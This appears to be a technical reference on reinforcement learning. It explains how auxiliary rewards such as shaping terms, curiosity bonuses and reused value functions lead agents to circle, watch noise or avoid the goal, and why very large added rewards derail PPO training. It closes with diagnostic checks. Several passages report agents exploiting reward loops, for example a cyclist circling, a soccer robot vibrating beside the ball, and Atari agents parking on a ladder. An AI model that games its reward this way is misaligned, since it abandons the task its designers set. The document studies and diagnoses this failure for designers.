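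With discounting, whether the same added reward is too large depends on the discount factor, gamma. By this reference's calculation, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 at a gamma of 0.99, so the agent does better to collect the goal's reward of 100. At 0.999 the loop is worth about 501, so the agent does better to keep looping. A designer who tests a shaping reward at one gamma and then raises gamma can therefore create the problem without changing any reward.

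Parr (2024) tells the bicycle story differently in *Shaping*, lecture slides from Brown University. In that version, the added reward is for balancing. The agent circles because its balancing rewards add up to more than the reward for arriving, and turning towards the goal risks a fall. This would be a per-step bonus of the kind discussed above. The account that Klassen quotes describes a reward for progress, so the original experiment is the loop case.

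The soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, had a much shorter loop. Parr again attributes the behaviour to the accumulated reward for touches outgrowing the reward for scoring. This can happen even when the reward for each touch is small. If a touch earns a hundredth of the reward for a goal and the robot touches the ball every other step forever, the discounted total equals the reward for five goals at a gamma of 0.999 (a calculation made for this reference). Parr notes that a designer could in principle balance the two rewards, but that this is hard in practice.

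### Bonuses for novelty that never wear off

An exploration bonus normally fades as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, but a bonus for prediction error does not fade where outcomes are random. The standard thought experiment is a television that shows noise. The agent can't predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus for as long as it watches.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) tests a curiosity bonus in a small environment with a television. Two states represent the television, and watching it moves the agent to one of them at random. A simple predictor learns all the other transitions after seeing each one once, but it predicts the television's next state correctly only half the time. Episodes last eight steps and gamma is 0.95. When the weight on the curiosity bonus is 4 or more, a Q-learning agent reliably ends up watching television instead of collecting the task reward.

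With a neural network the result is less clear-cut. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the last room. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel. Learning became drastically slower, but some agents still learned to collect the task reward consistently after long enough training.

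Randomness in the controls can have the same effect as a television. Atari researchers often make the game repeat the previous action at random, so that an agent cannot memorise a fixed sequence of actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, an agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across. Burda and colleagues report that this agent scored 400, while PPO without any bonus scored 2,497.

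Their alternative, random network distillation, scored 8,152. It rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that sees only the current observation. This output is deterministic, so the error can in principle fall to zero everywhere. Random content in the observation can still attract the agent for a while, because every new combination looks unfamiliar. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this by adding a random number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. The success rate of PPO with random network distillation fell by about 11%, and that of a goal-conditioned method fell by 8%. The PPO agent also spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent. The loss may have been moderate because the random number only expanded the maze to 371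 distinct states, few enough for the novelty to wear off.

Another approach rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for their error. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but for a long time it required too much computation to use at scale. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gave similar rewards for predictable and random transitions from the start, and both rewards fell to zero after about 150 steps. An earlier noise-resistant method took about 400 steps and temporarily rewarded the two kinds differently.

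The behaviour that Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls" is milder than these failures, though it is often listed with them. Their agent in Montezuma's Revenge jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because the agent rarely survives long enough to see many of them. The agent usually started doing this only after it had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, and there is no sign that the bonus displaced a reward it knew how to earn.

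### Paying for the same future benefit again and again

A reused value function is a particularly bad per-step reward. In the corridor, cell C has a value of 1 because the agent can collect the goal reward from there. If the agent receives this value as a reward for standing in C, it is rewarded for the goal before reaching it, and it can collect the same reward again by returning to C.

Take the corridor's correct values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and add them at full weight to the task reward. An agent that walks from A to the goal now receives 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B, and 1 in C plus 1 for the goal. After discounting, each of these four amounts is worth 0.81, for a total of 3.24. The agent has received the value of a single goal reward four times, although it took the shortest route. If it turns round in C instead and moves between B and C forever, its return from A is 9.3. A small weight on the added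 values prevents this, but in this corridor the weight has to stay below 0.12. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved how sensitive the best policy can be to this mistake. They distinguish terminal goals, which are worth having for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are worth reaching only because they lead to something else. A reward function conflates the two if, up to scaling and a constant, it is a mixture

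(1 − β) × reward + β × value

with any β above zero. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that pays nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. It then reaches the instrumental goal, which costs 1, and from there the terminal goal, which pays a large amount M and returns it to the common state. The agent may also stay at the instrumental goal, losing 1 at every step.

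With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward function mistakenly assigns +1 instead of −1 to the instrumental goal, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while a full round appears to earn only 21/102, or about 0.21. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay, which actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above 0.198, about 1% of M, has this effect. The numbers in this paragraph were calculated for this reference. Marklund and colleagues showed that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, this worst policy is the best one under the mistaken reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

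The theorem covers only the three-state example, and it concerns average reward per step rather than discounted return. But the two properties behind it are common: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can visit some valuable but unrewarding states any number of times. A maze whose episodes end at the goal is an extreme case of both, since the student can reach the goal only once per episode but can stand on the square beside it until time runs out.

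Marklund and colleagues also point to 2018 experiments by Ibarz and others, which trained Atari agents with learned reward functions. These functions tended to give reward when the true reward was still to come. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

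The problem comes from using the value itself as the reward, since other quantities derived from it are harmless. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others on using the best policy's advantage function as the reward. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so no loop can yield a positive total reward and the best policies remain the best. However, agents still did poorly in several episodic tasks when the reward only approximated the advantage.

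### What more training can and cannot repair

When avoiding the task gives the highest total return, a remedy has to change the reward or how the agent accounts for the end of an episode. More data, a larger network or a more stable algorithm may even make an agent that sometimes succeeds by accident stop succeeding at all. More training can help only if the incentive to avoid the task fades, as it does when it comes from a novelty bonus that wears off.

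An over-large added reward can also ruin learning when it doesn't change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, a uniform bonus of ten million per step doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a perfect learner would still solve the task. But a real critic with a gamma of 0.999 would have to detect differences of about 1 between values of about ten billion. An agent that fails for this reason collects less total reward than one that does the task, whereas the circling cyclist collected more by avoiding its task.

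## Why the learning algorithm loses the smaller reward

Experiments confirm that a uniform bonus can ruin learning in a task that never ends, even though it doesn't change the best policy there. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five standard algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots and Atari games with the time limits removed. All five performed poorly when every reward included the same constant offset. When the algorithms subtracted a learned estimate of the average reward, the offset no longer affected their performance, so the size of the rewards must have caused the failure.

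### Small differences between large values

The offset raises all values alike, so the differences between states become small by comparison. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other steps. At a gamma of 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the highest and lowest values is about 2 in both cases, but it falls from 44% of the average value to 2%.

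Even ordinary tasks come close to having this problem. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) measured the values that a trained agent estimated in the Atari game Seaquest. On average, the best action was worth only 0.04 more than the second best, while the average state was worth about 15. An error of 0.3% can therefore reverse the order of the two actions, and according to the paper, small amounts of noise can make the policy switch abruptly.

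Now take a value of 10 million, as in Schraner's value maps, and a task reward of at most 1. If the critic's error is 0.1%, it amounts to 10,000. Averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n, so it would take 10,000², or 100 million, samples to bring the noise down to 1. That is ten times as many steps as Schraner's student took in its entire training, and even then the noise would only equal the largest possible task reward. (This calculation was made for this reference.)

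A critic's errors tend to be correlated, both across states and across visits to the same state. If the estimate is too high by the same amount e in every state, most of the error cancels in the temporal-difference error, leaving γe − e. With a gamma of 0.999, a uniform overestimate of 10,000 lowers each temporal-difference error by only 10, whatever the action. Errors that differ from state to state don't cancel this way, and they recur on every visit until the critic's estimates change, so more samples don't average them away.

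If the agent keeps its values in a table, a large offset only delays learning. Suppose an entry starts at zero, its target is fixed at 10 million, and each update removes a tenth of the error. The entry is within 1 of its target after 153 updates. Naik and colleagues saw such a delay in a task with seven states in a row. A learner with uncentred rewards eventually became as accurate as one given the true average reward, but it took longer. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so it may never reach this accuracy.

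### Rounding

The 32-bit, or single-precision, format keeps only 24 binary digits of each number, so the numbers it can store near 10 million are 1 apart. If a program adds a task reward between 0 and 1 to a value of 10 million and stores the sum in this format, it rounds the reward to 0 or 1.

In Schraner's mazes, a success pays between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the student reaches the goal. Rewards below 0.5 would disappear, which means every success that takes more than 56% of the allowed steps. All faster successes would count as exactly 1, so the student would have no reason to prefer a route of 18 steps to one of 28. The advantages suffer more, because PPO sums many temporal-difference errors. With a uniform value of 10 million, that sum is about 196 million, where representable numbers are 16 apart. An extra reward of 1 then usually leaves the stored sum unchanged. (These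 figures, too, were calculated for this reference.)

Rounding matters only when the added reward is extremely large. At an added reward of 1,000, the spacing between adjacent single-precision numbers is 0.00006, far too small for rounding to erase a task reward. Double precision would remove the rounding problem even at 10 million, but it would not reduce the critic's errors.

### Dividing by the spread

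Before PPO updates the policy, most implementations, including Schraner's, normalise the advantages in each batch:

normalised advantage = (A − mean of A) / standard deviation of A

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the reason: reward scales vary greatly between environments, and normalisation should make the updates independent of them. But the algorithm normalises the sum of the task's advantages and the auxiliary ones. If the two are uncorrelated, with standard deviations σ_task and σ_aux, the correlation between the task's advantage and the normalised total is

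σ_task / √(σ_task² + σ_aux²)

In the three-cell corridor from the first section, stepping right from C had an advantage of 0.33 for the coin-tossing agent, and the standard deviation of all advantages was about 0.25 if the agent visits the cells equally often. Normalisation turns the 0.33 into 1.3. With an auxiliary reward whose advantages have a standard deviation of 10, the same 0.33 becomes 0.033, and the correlation is 0.025. At a standard deviation of 1,000, it becomes 0.00033. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

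Only the spread of the bonus matters here. A bonus that is the same everywhere drops out when the algorithm subtracts the mean, but the critic's errors in estimating it remain. If errors of 10,000 that vary between states enter the advantages, they obscure the task reward as much as a real bonus with the same spread would.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a more general formula that includes the covariance between the rewards. It applies to GRPO, an algorithm that trains language models by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The formula implies that when the auxiliary reward is very large, the task reward's correlation with the combined reward is about the same as its correlation with the auxiliary reward. Such an auxiliary reward therefore still guides the agent towards the task if it usually agrees with the task reward, but hides the task if the two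 are unrelated.

The effect also appeared in a simple problem with 50 actions and three rewards. For any action, the rewards had nearly the same average, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO compared eight sampled actions at a time, and over five random seeds it failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly. When the algorithm normalised each reward separately, it learned all three. The same action was best for every reward, so the difficulty came from noise in one reward hiding the precise information in another, not from a conflict between goals.

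*CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the division changes the scale of the whole update but preserves the relative weights of the rewards, so the division itself does not favour the larger reward. In the 50-action test, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division, had the same difficulty. However, the division does change the task's strength relative to terms that stay at a fixed size. Schraner's PPO also had an entropy bonus, weighted at 0.01, that encourages the policy to keep its choices random. A task advantage that has shrunk to 0.00033 has little influence beside this bonus.

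### One network and one limited update

In many PPO implementations, the policy and the critic share most of their network and train on a single loss. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a controller for a flexible beam, writes this loss out. In simplified form it is

loss = policy loss + c_v × (V − target)² − c_e × entropy

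where c_v and c_e are fixed weights. The gradient of this loss tells the optimiser how to change each weight in the network. Gradient clipping limits its overall length: if the length exceeds a maximum, the algorithm shrinks every part by the same factor.

The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so a critic with very large targets produces very large gradients. The policy's gradient stays moderate because its advantages are normalised. Clipping then shrinks both gradients together, and the critic's gradient accounts for nearly all of the maximum norm that clipping allows.

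Clipping can greatly shrink the policy's gradient even if the added reward doesn't reach millions. Suppose the policy's gradient has length 1, the critic's gradient has a length equal to its error, and the two are at right angles. Schraner's settings were a c_v of 0.5 and a maximum length of 0.5. A critic that inherits a uniform estimate c starts the next task with an error of 19.6c, as calculated in the section on reused value functions. If c is 0.14, the error is 2.7, and clipping reduces the policy's gradient from 1 to 0.17. If c is 10, the error is 196, and clipping reduces the policy's gradient to 0.0026.

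Schraner's optimiser, Adam, could compensate for part of this loss. It divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes, so a constant reduction in the gradients has little effect on updates to the policy's own output layer. But with Adam's usual settings, that average covers about 1,000 updates, and the listed hyperparameters imply only about 2,000 updates in the whole run. If the gradients suddenly become much smaller, the policy learns slowly until the average falls to match. An optimiser that started afresh on each task would avoid this delay. Adam cannot compensate in the same way in the shared layers, because the critic's large gradient and the policy's small one pass through the same weights.

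The clipping argument is a calculation, but experiments have measured harm from using one network for both rewards. *Agent57* (2020) describes a test in an empty 15-by-15 room with a coin placed at random. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A single network learned the action-values of several policies, each giving a different weight to an exploration bonus. One policy gave the bonus no weight, so its best behaviour was to walk straight to the coin. It increasingly failed to do this as the bonus for the other policies grew. It was far more robust to the larger bonus when separate networks learned the task's values and the bonus's values.

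This demonstrates the problem almost directly, because the failing policy's own reward never changed. The paper proves that separate and joint training are equivalent under simple gradient descent, so the difference must come from the network or the optimiser. It suggests that the difference arose because the shared network had to represent very different values for different policies. It adds that the effect would disappear if collecting the coin did not end the episode, since all the policies could then begin by collecting it. On ten difficult Atari games, removing the separation from the full agent lowered its score by more than 20%.

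Interference between gradients is a common explanation for such results. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives it as the main reason for using separate networks. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) argues that rewards of different sizes in a shared network effectively receive different learning rates. In its experiments, fixed weights between 0.001 and 1 for the exploration bonus did not work well because the size of the bonus changed during training. These experiments tracked scores, not the gradients from the two rewards, so the interference is inferred rather than measured.

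In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained PPO agents on 57 Atari games, whose highest possible scores range from 10 to 89 million. PPO did much worse with the original rewards than with rewards cut off at 1. Of the five techniques tested, compressing the critic's targets with a logarithm helped by far the most. This technique leaves the rewards in the advantages uncompressed, which again suggests that PPO's difficulty with large rewards lies mainly in fitting the critic. However, the large rewards came from the task itself, so the study does not show that a large reward makes the algorithm lose a smaller one.

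### Lasting damage to the network

Training on large targets can also cause loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning anything new than a freshly initialised one. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assigned each image an arbitrary number between −1 and 1, added the same constant (0, 8, 16 or 32) to every number, and trained networks to predict the results. They then trained each network on a new set of numbers. The larger the first constant, the worse the network fitted the new numbers, even when no constant was added to them.

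The targets' large average caused the damage, since targets that were scaled up but centred on zero did no comparable damage. A network could in principle represent the average with the single bias weight in its output layer, but these networks encoded it in the features that feed that layer, where one direction came to dominate all others. The largest singular value of the feature matrix, which measures the strength of that direction, was around a thousand when the targets averaged zero and around a hundred million when they averaged 100. The networks then had to learn the differences between images from the much weaker directions that remained.

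Lyle and colleagues found the same problem in a reinforcement-learning task that closely resembles one with a uniform bonus. The agent sees an image and receives 1 for choosing the right label, and its choice doesn't affect the next image. The correct action-values are therefore 1 or 0 plus a constant of roughly 1 / (1 − γ), which is around 100 when γ is 0.99. The network lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, which keeps the activity within each layer at a standard size.

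Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, increased the constant in steps from 0 to 32, training one network for 5,000 updates at each step. Over 30 random seeds, networks trained with squared error fit the new targets more slowly as the constant grew. Networks that used classification, predicting probabilities for 101 fixed values between −40 and 40, reached about the same error at every step. This approach requires a known range of targets. If the 101 values had to cover −10 million to 10 million, they would be 200,000 apart, and a difference of 1 in the target would shift the probabilities by 0.000005 (calculated for this report).

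How the damage occurs in PPO is less certain. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the hypothesis that large errors cause large gradients, which make the weights grow quickly. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from their current policy's data. It found that large weights predicted the loss of plasticity but large gradients did not. This correlation does not prove that large weights cause the loss.

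Loss of plasticity would explain why Schraner's combined runs never recovered, since those students carried the same weights from task to task, but it is a less plausible cause of the initial collapse. Lyle and colleagues observed distorted features after a few hundred updates, whereas the students' scores probably fell to zero within about 20 updates. The offsets Lyle and colleagues used were also tiny compared with 10 million, so the strength of the effect at that size is unknown.

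### A policy that stops exploring

The policy may also become nearly deterministic before the agent has found the task reward often enough to learn from it. The agent then rarely tries anything else, so correcting the critic at that point would be too late. Pop-Art, a 2016 method that rescales the critic's targets, could not by itself make the agent resume actions it no longer takes.

Advantage normalisation can contribute to this because it gives the advantages the same spread in every batch, even if they consist entirely of critic errors. Sullivan and colleagues pass on a related warning from the developers of DreamerV3, another reinforcement-learning algorithm: when rewards are sparse, dividing returns by a small standard deviation amplifies noise and can prevent sufficient exploration. Random errors would partly cancel because they push the policy in changing directions, but a persistent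 error that makes one action look better would push it the same way each time.

Schraner's student chose among six actions. If it chooses at random, a particular sequence of six actions has a probability of 1 in 46,656. If it chooses one useless action 99% of the time and the other five equally often, a particular sequence of six actions drawn only from those five has a probability of about 1 in 16 quadrillion. Other routes may also lead to the goal, but the student is unlikely to complete any of them.

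PPO's clip slows this process but doesn't prevent it. An action that starts at a probability of one sixth, and whose probability is multiplied by 1.2 with each batch, passes 90% after ten batches. The student trained on about that many batches before its scores collapsed, according to the listed settings. The probabilities and batch count were calculated for this reference. The match may be a coincidence, because the clip is not a strict limit, the entropy bonus works against saturation, and the thesis has no plot of the student's action probabilities. Montezuma's Revenge provides stronger evidence for saturation, described in the section on potential-based and bounded shaping.

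### Which obstacle comes first

These problems appear at very different sizes of the added reward. The table, calculated for this reference, uses Schraner's settings and the assumptions above. In the table, c is both the added reward per step and the estimate the critic inherits.

| c | Policy's share of the clipped gradient | Critic error of 0.1% | Spacing of single-precision numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
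| 0.14 | 34% | 0.00014 | 0.00000001 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 0.00006 |
| 10 million | 0.0000005% | 10,000 | 1 |

Competition inside the shared network is already severe when the added reward is 10. Critic errors become as large as the task reward when the added reward is about 1,000, and rounding errors do so only when it is in the millions. The optimiser's settings suggest that the combined runs collapsed while the added reward was still small. If so, the shared network is a more likely cause than critic errors or rounding.

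The incentive to avoid the goal appears at an even smaller bonus, about 0.01 per step in a small room. The collapse in Schraner's mazes therefore can't show by itself that any of these learning problems occurred. Repeating the combined runs in mazes where the episode never ends and the student returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal could separate the explanations. A uniform added reward would then give the student no reason to avoid the goal, so a second collapse would have to come from the learning algorithm.

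## How to recognise the failure in a training run

A task score stuck at zero fits every failure described so far. To tell these failures apart, a designer needs to know what the critic predicts, how much of each reward the agent collects, and how the agent behaves near the goal.

### Reading a value map

In a grid world, the quickest check is to plot the critic's estimate for every square, as Schraner did. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a square n steps away has a value of γⁿ⁻¹ under the best policy, so the values in a healthy map rise towards the goal. The healthy rows in the table are calculated for this reference. The other rows are invented, and the scattered and inflated values were chosen to match the levels in Schraner's maps.

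| Map | 10 steps from goal | 7 steps | 4 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, gamma 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Healthy, gamma 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Scattered | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Untrained, or no reward found | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Flat and inflated | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

At a gamma of 0.999, even a correct map varies by less than 1% across the room, so it looks flat if the colour scale starts at zero. The scale should run from the map's minimum to its maximum. This also magnifies noise, so the numbers should be printed beside the scale.

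A flat map can have several causes. An untrained critic usually gives values near zero everywhere, and so does a correct critic if the agent never finds the goal. PPO can also flatten the estimates without any added reward. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found this both in language-model reasoning and in a small controlled decision problem, and the effect grew with the number of states. The paper attributes this to all states in an episode sharing the same final return as their training target, which favours similar estimates.

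The size of the values in the map therefore matters as much as their pattern. In Schraner's mazes, a success pays at most 1 and ends the episode, so no true value of the task reward can exceed 1. The looser general bound from the first section allows values up to 1,000 at a gamma of 0.999. Estimates of ten million exceed both limits, so they can't come from the task reward alone.

The next comparison is between the critic's value estimates and the bound on the total reward. An added reward of 100,000 per step allows values of up to 100 million, so an estimate of 10 million may be correct. If the estimates exceed the bound, the critic is wrong.

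A single reading above the bound doesn't prove lasting failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) used tasks whose true values had to lie between −100 and 100. In many runs the estimates quickly grew unrealistically large, then shrank to plausible sizes. The trend over time is more informative. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studied soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. On tasks where training never diverged, typical estimates ended between 132 and about 1,000. In diverging runs without gradient clipping, estimates were on the order of 100,000 when the alarm went off.

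A more direct check is to run the current policy many times from the same state and average the returns. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* uses this method to test critics. For an agent with an added reward, the designer should compute one average for the task reward and another for the total. If the total is huge and the critic's estimate matches it, the high values on the map come from the added reward. If the estimate is far above the total, the error is in the critic.

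### Logging each reward separately

For every episode, the log should contain the return from each reward, the episode's length and the reason it ended. It should record the auxiliary return multiplied by its weight, because the weight alone does not show how much the reward contributes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training language models with reinforcement learning, makes this point and gives the example of a search agent that received a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for side goals such as low cost. The total looked healthy and the side goals improved, but the share of exactly correct answers fell.

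The average logged return from each reward shows which reward is larger, and the standard deviation shows which varies more between episodes. Comparing the spread of the advantages from each reward is also useful for PPO, because normalisation removes a bonus that is the same everywhere.

Some changes in these logs are harmless. According to PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, the critic's loss often rises early in training because its estimates start near zero and the agent keeps finding new rewards. A novelty bonus that resets each episode may stay constant or increase. A bonus for novelty across all of training should decrease, and the task reward should start to rise as the bonus shrinks.

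Plotting task return against total return, with one point per episode, helps reveal the failure. With the constant bonus of 0.14 from the section on avoiding the task, a quick success had a total return of 1.8 and an episode that ran out of time had 13.3. The points then slope downwards because the agent gets more total reward when it fails.

If the log contains no successes, the designer can script one, for instance by moving the agent along the shortest path to the goal, and compute its total return with the current version of the added reward. If this return is lower than the agent's average, the agent gets more reward by avoiding the task. If it is higher, completing the task would bring more reward, but the agent has failed to learn how.

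### Evaluating the policy on the task alone

To measure task performance, the designer freezes the policy, runs a set of episodes and counts only the task reward. The set needs to be large enough to detect rare successes, because even after 100 episodes without one, the true success rate could be as high as 3% (calculated for this reference, at 95% confidence).

A policy may fail because the agent never found the task reward. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the average return of the learned policy with that of the best 5% of episodes collected during training. If both are low, the agent has not explored enough. If the best episodes have a much higher return than the policy, the agent has found good behaviour but has not learned to repeat it.

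Berseth tested PPO and the value-based algorithm DQN with four random seeds per experiment. The best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy's score stayed near zero although training had produced many high-scoring episodes. Adding random network distillation, the exploration bonus described earlier, improved returns but widened the gap between the best experience and the learned policy. For an agent with an added reward, this comparison should use task return only, because otherwise the best episodes may just be those with the most bonus. In a random environment, lucky episodes can also inflate the top 5%. A wide gap is consistent with both goal avoidance and a hidden task reward, so it rules out only a plain lack of exploration.

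An early drop in the policy's entropy towards zero suggests that the agent has stopped exploring. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. With six actions, it is 1.79 for a uniform choice and 0.07 for a policy that takes one action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% equally among the others (calculated for this reference, using natural logarithms).

An agent that avoids the goal and one that is lost can both run every episode to the time limit. One way to tell them apart is to place the agent directly in front of the goal and read off the probability that it steps forward. For an agent choosing uniformly at random among six actions, this probability is one in six. An agent that has learned to avoid the goal will rarely step forward there, though it may do so freely elsewhere. A policy that has collapsed onto one action will choose that action wherever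 the agent is placed.

### Rerunning with less added reward

The most direct test of an auxiliary reward is to train again without it. If the agent now solves the task, the added reward was doing harm. If it still fails, the result is inconclusive, because the task may be too hard without the extra guidance or the set-up may have another fault. Schraner's student agents, for example, also collapsed in the largest empty room when trained without an added reward.

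A run at a tenth of the weight can show whether a smaller hint would help, but a tenth may still be far too much. A tenth of Schraner's weight, for example, would still be a hundred times the 0.001 at which growth begins. A value of 0.14 would become a bonus of 0.014 per step, also above the 0.011 at which avoiding the goal pays in a small room. The rerun could therefore fail for the same reasons as the original, and a designer might wrongly conclude that the size of the added reward was not to blame. A weight of 0.0005 would be below both thresholds. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

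The designer can test for a growing loop by freezing the added reward in its current form and continuing training. If the critics' estimates were growing because each critic supplied the next one's reward, they should level off.

Reruns need enough random seeds to separate an effect from chance. Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs per setting:

n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z-values are 1.96 and 0.84. With a standard deviation of 1.1, as in Schraner's best reward-transfer result, detecting a difference of 1 in the total mean return would take about 19 runs per setting (calculated for this reference). Two or three runs per setting are enough to detect a complete collapse if the runs are otherwise consistent.

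### One value estimate per reward

Logs record what the agent has collected but not what it expects to collect. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained these expectations by giving the critic one output for each reward component. Each output learns from its own component, and the policy learns from the weighted sum:

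Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

The researchers at Sony AI built this into soft actor-critic. They also defined a measure called influence, for tasks with continuous actions such as motor forces. It compares the direction in which the full Q would push the action with the direction after removing component i:

influence of i = step size × ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

The difference between Q and Q₋ᵢ is wᵢQᵢ, so influence measures how steeply the weighted component changes with the action. Dividing each component's influence by the sum over all components gives its share.

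A component whose value is nearly the same for every action has almost no influence, even if that value is huge. The designer therefore has to plot the component values as well as their influence, because a plot of influence alone might not reveal a flat value function, even one inflated to ten million.

In the penalty case, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. It receives a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. A random policy falls far more often than it walks, and early in training many agents stood still. According to the separate estimates, they did so because the penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, whose predicted value was near zero.

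MacGlashan and colleagues then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, this significantly increased forward progress in the first 200,000 gradient steps. Agents trained with the full penalty also learned good policies eventually, so the penalty had only slowed learning. How fast the weight rose is uncertain. They report that it came close to 1 after a million gradient steps, but by this reference's calculation, their formula and settings would bring it to 0.99 after about 7,000.

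Estimating each reward term separately also reveals errors that the sum can hide. In a moon-landing task, some predictions for the crash penalty were positive, which is impossible for a penalty. Predictions of the landing reward were flat near the end of the episode because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown, during which the observations didn't change. Adding the time since the lander stopped moving to the observations cut the typical prediction error from 5.61 to 1.05.

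In tests on eight environments, a simple version of the method did worse than ordinary soft actor-critic. The best version, which reduces conflicts between the components' gradients, slightly outperformed soft actor-critic overall, but on the obstacle task it trained at 26 steps per second instead of 174. Calculating influence requires action-values, which PPO's critic does not provide. A PPO critic can still have separate outputs for the task and auxiliary values, but MacGlashan and colleagues caution that these estimates are less closely tied to the policy's decisions when the policy learns from observed returns.

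### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Later tools make it easier to separate the rewards or examine them in more detail. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite a reward function's code so that it returns each component separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected reward by time step as well as by component. For an agent stuck in a loop, this should show expected auxiliary reward continuing far into the future and no expected task reward.

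*Strategy Masking* (2025) lets the designer change the weights of the separate action-values after training. This is quicker than rerunning the training but can't replace it. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) points out that reweighting fixed estimates only tests how sensitive they are to the weights, because the estimates still describe the old policy.

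Splitting the critic can also change the run it is meant to diagnose. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) compared two ways of training the same four-output critic, one fitting each component and the other fitting only their sum. Fitting each component can alter the outputs' shared features without adding any information useful for decisions. A designer should therefore check that the failure still occurs with the split critic.

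Other tools use more than the value estimates. *RDA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to watch the agent's behaviour and revise the reward function, but every candidate reward needs a full training run. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that different faults in the reinforcement training of language models leave different patterns across several signals. Two kinds of reward fault mainly changed the slope and range of the reward curve, while a third also disturbed the policy's entropy. This supports checking the signs together.

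### Matching signs to causes

This table draws on the checks above, and a run can fit more than one row. For example, Schraner's combined runs may have started with goal avoidance and later developed a growing loop.

| Cause | Value estimates | Rewards and behaviour | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing loop | Keep rising each time the added reward is updated | Added reward grows; task return falls or stays at zero | Freeze the added reward: the estimates level off |
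| Goal avoidance | Above the task-reward bound; no rise towards the goal | Total return rises as task return falls; episodes run to the time limit | A scripted success earns less total reward than the agent |
| Lost signal | Differences between states are small compared with the critic's errors | Agent succeeds at times but does not learn to repeat it | A scripted success earns more total reward than the agent, and a lower weight restores learning |
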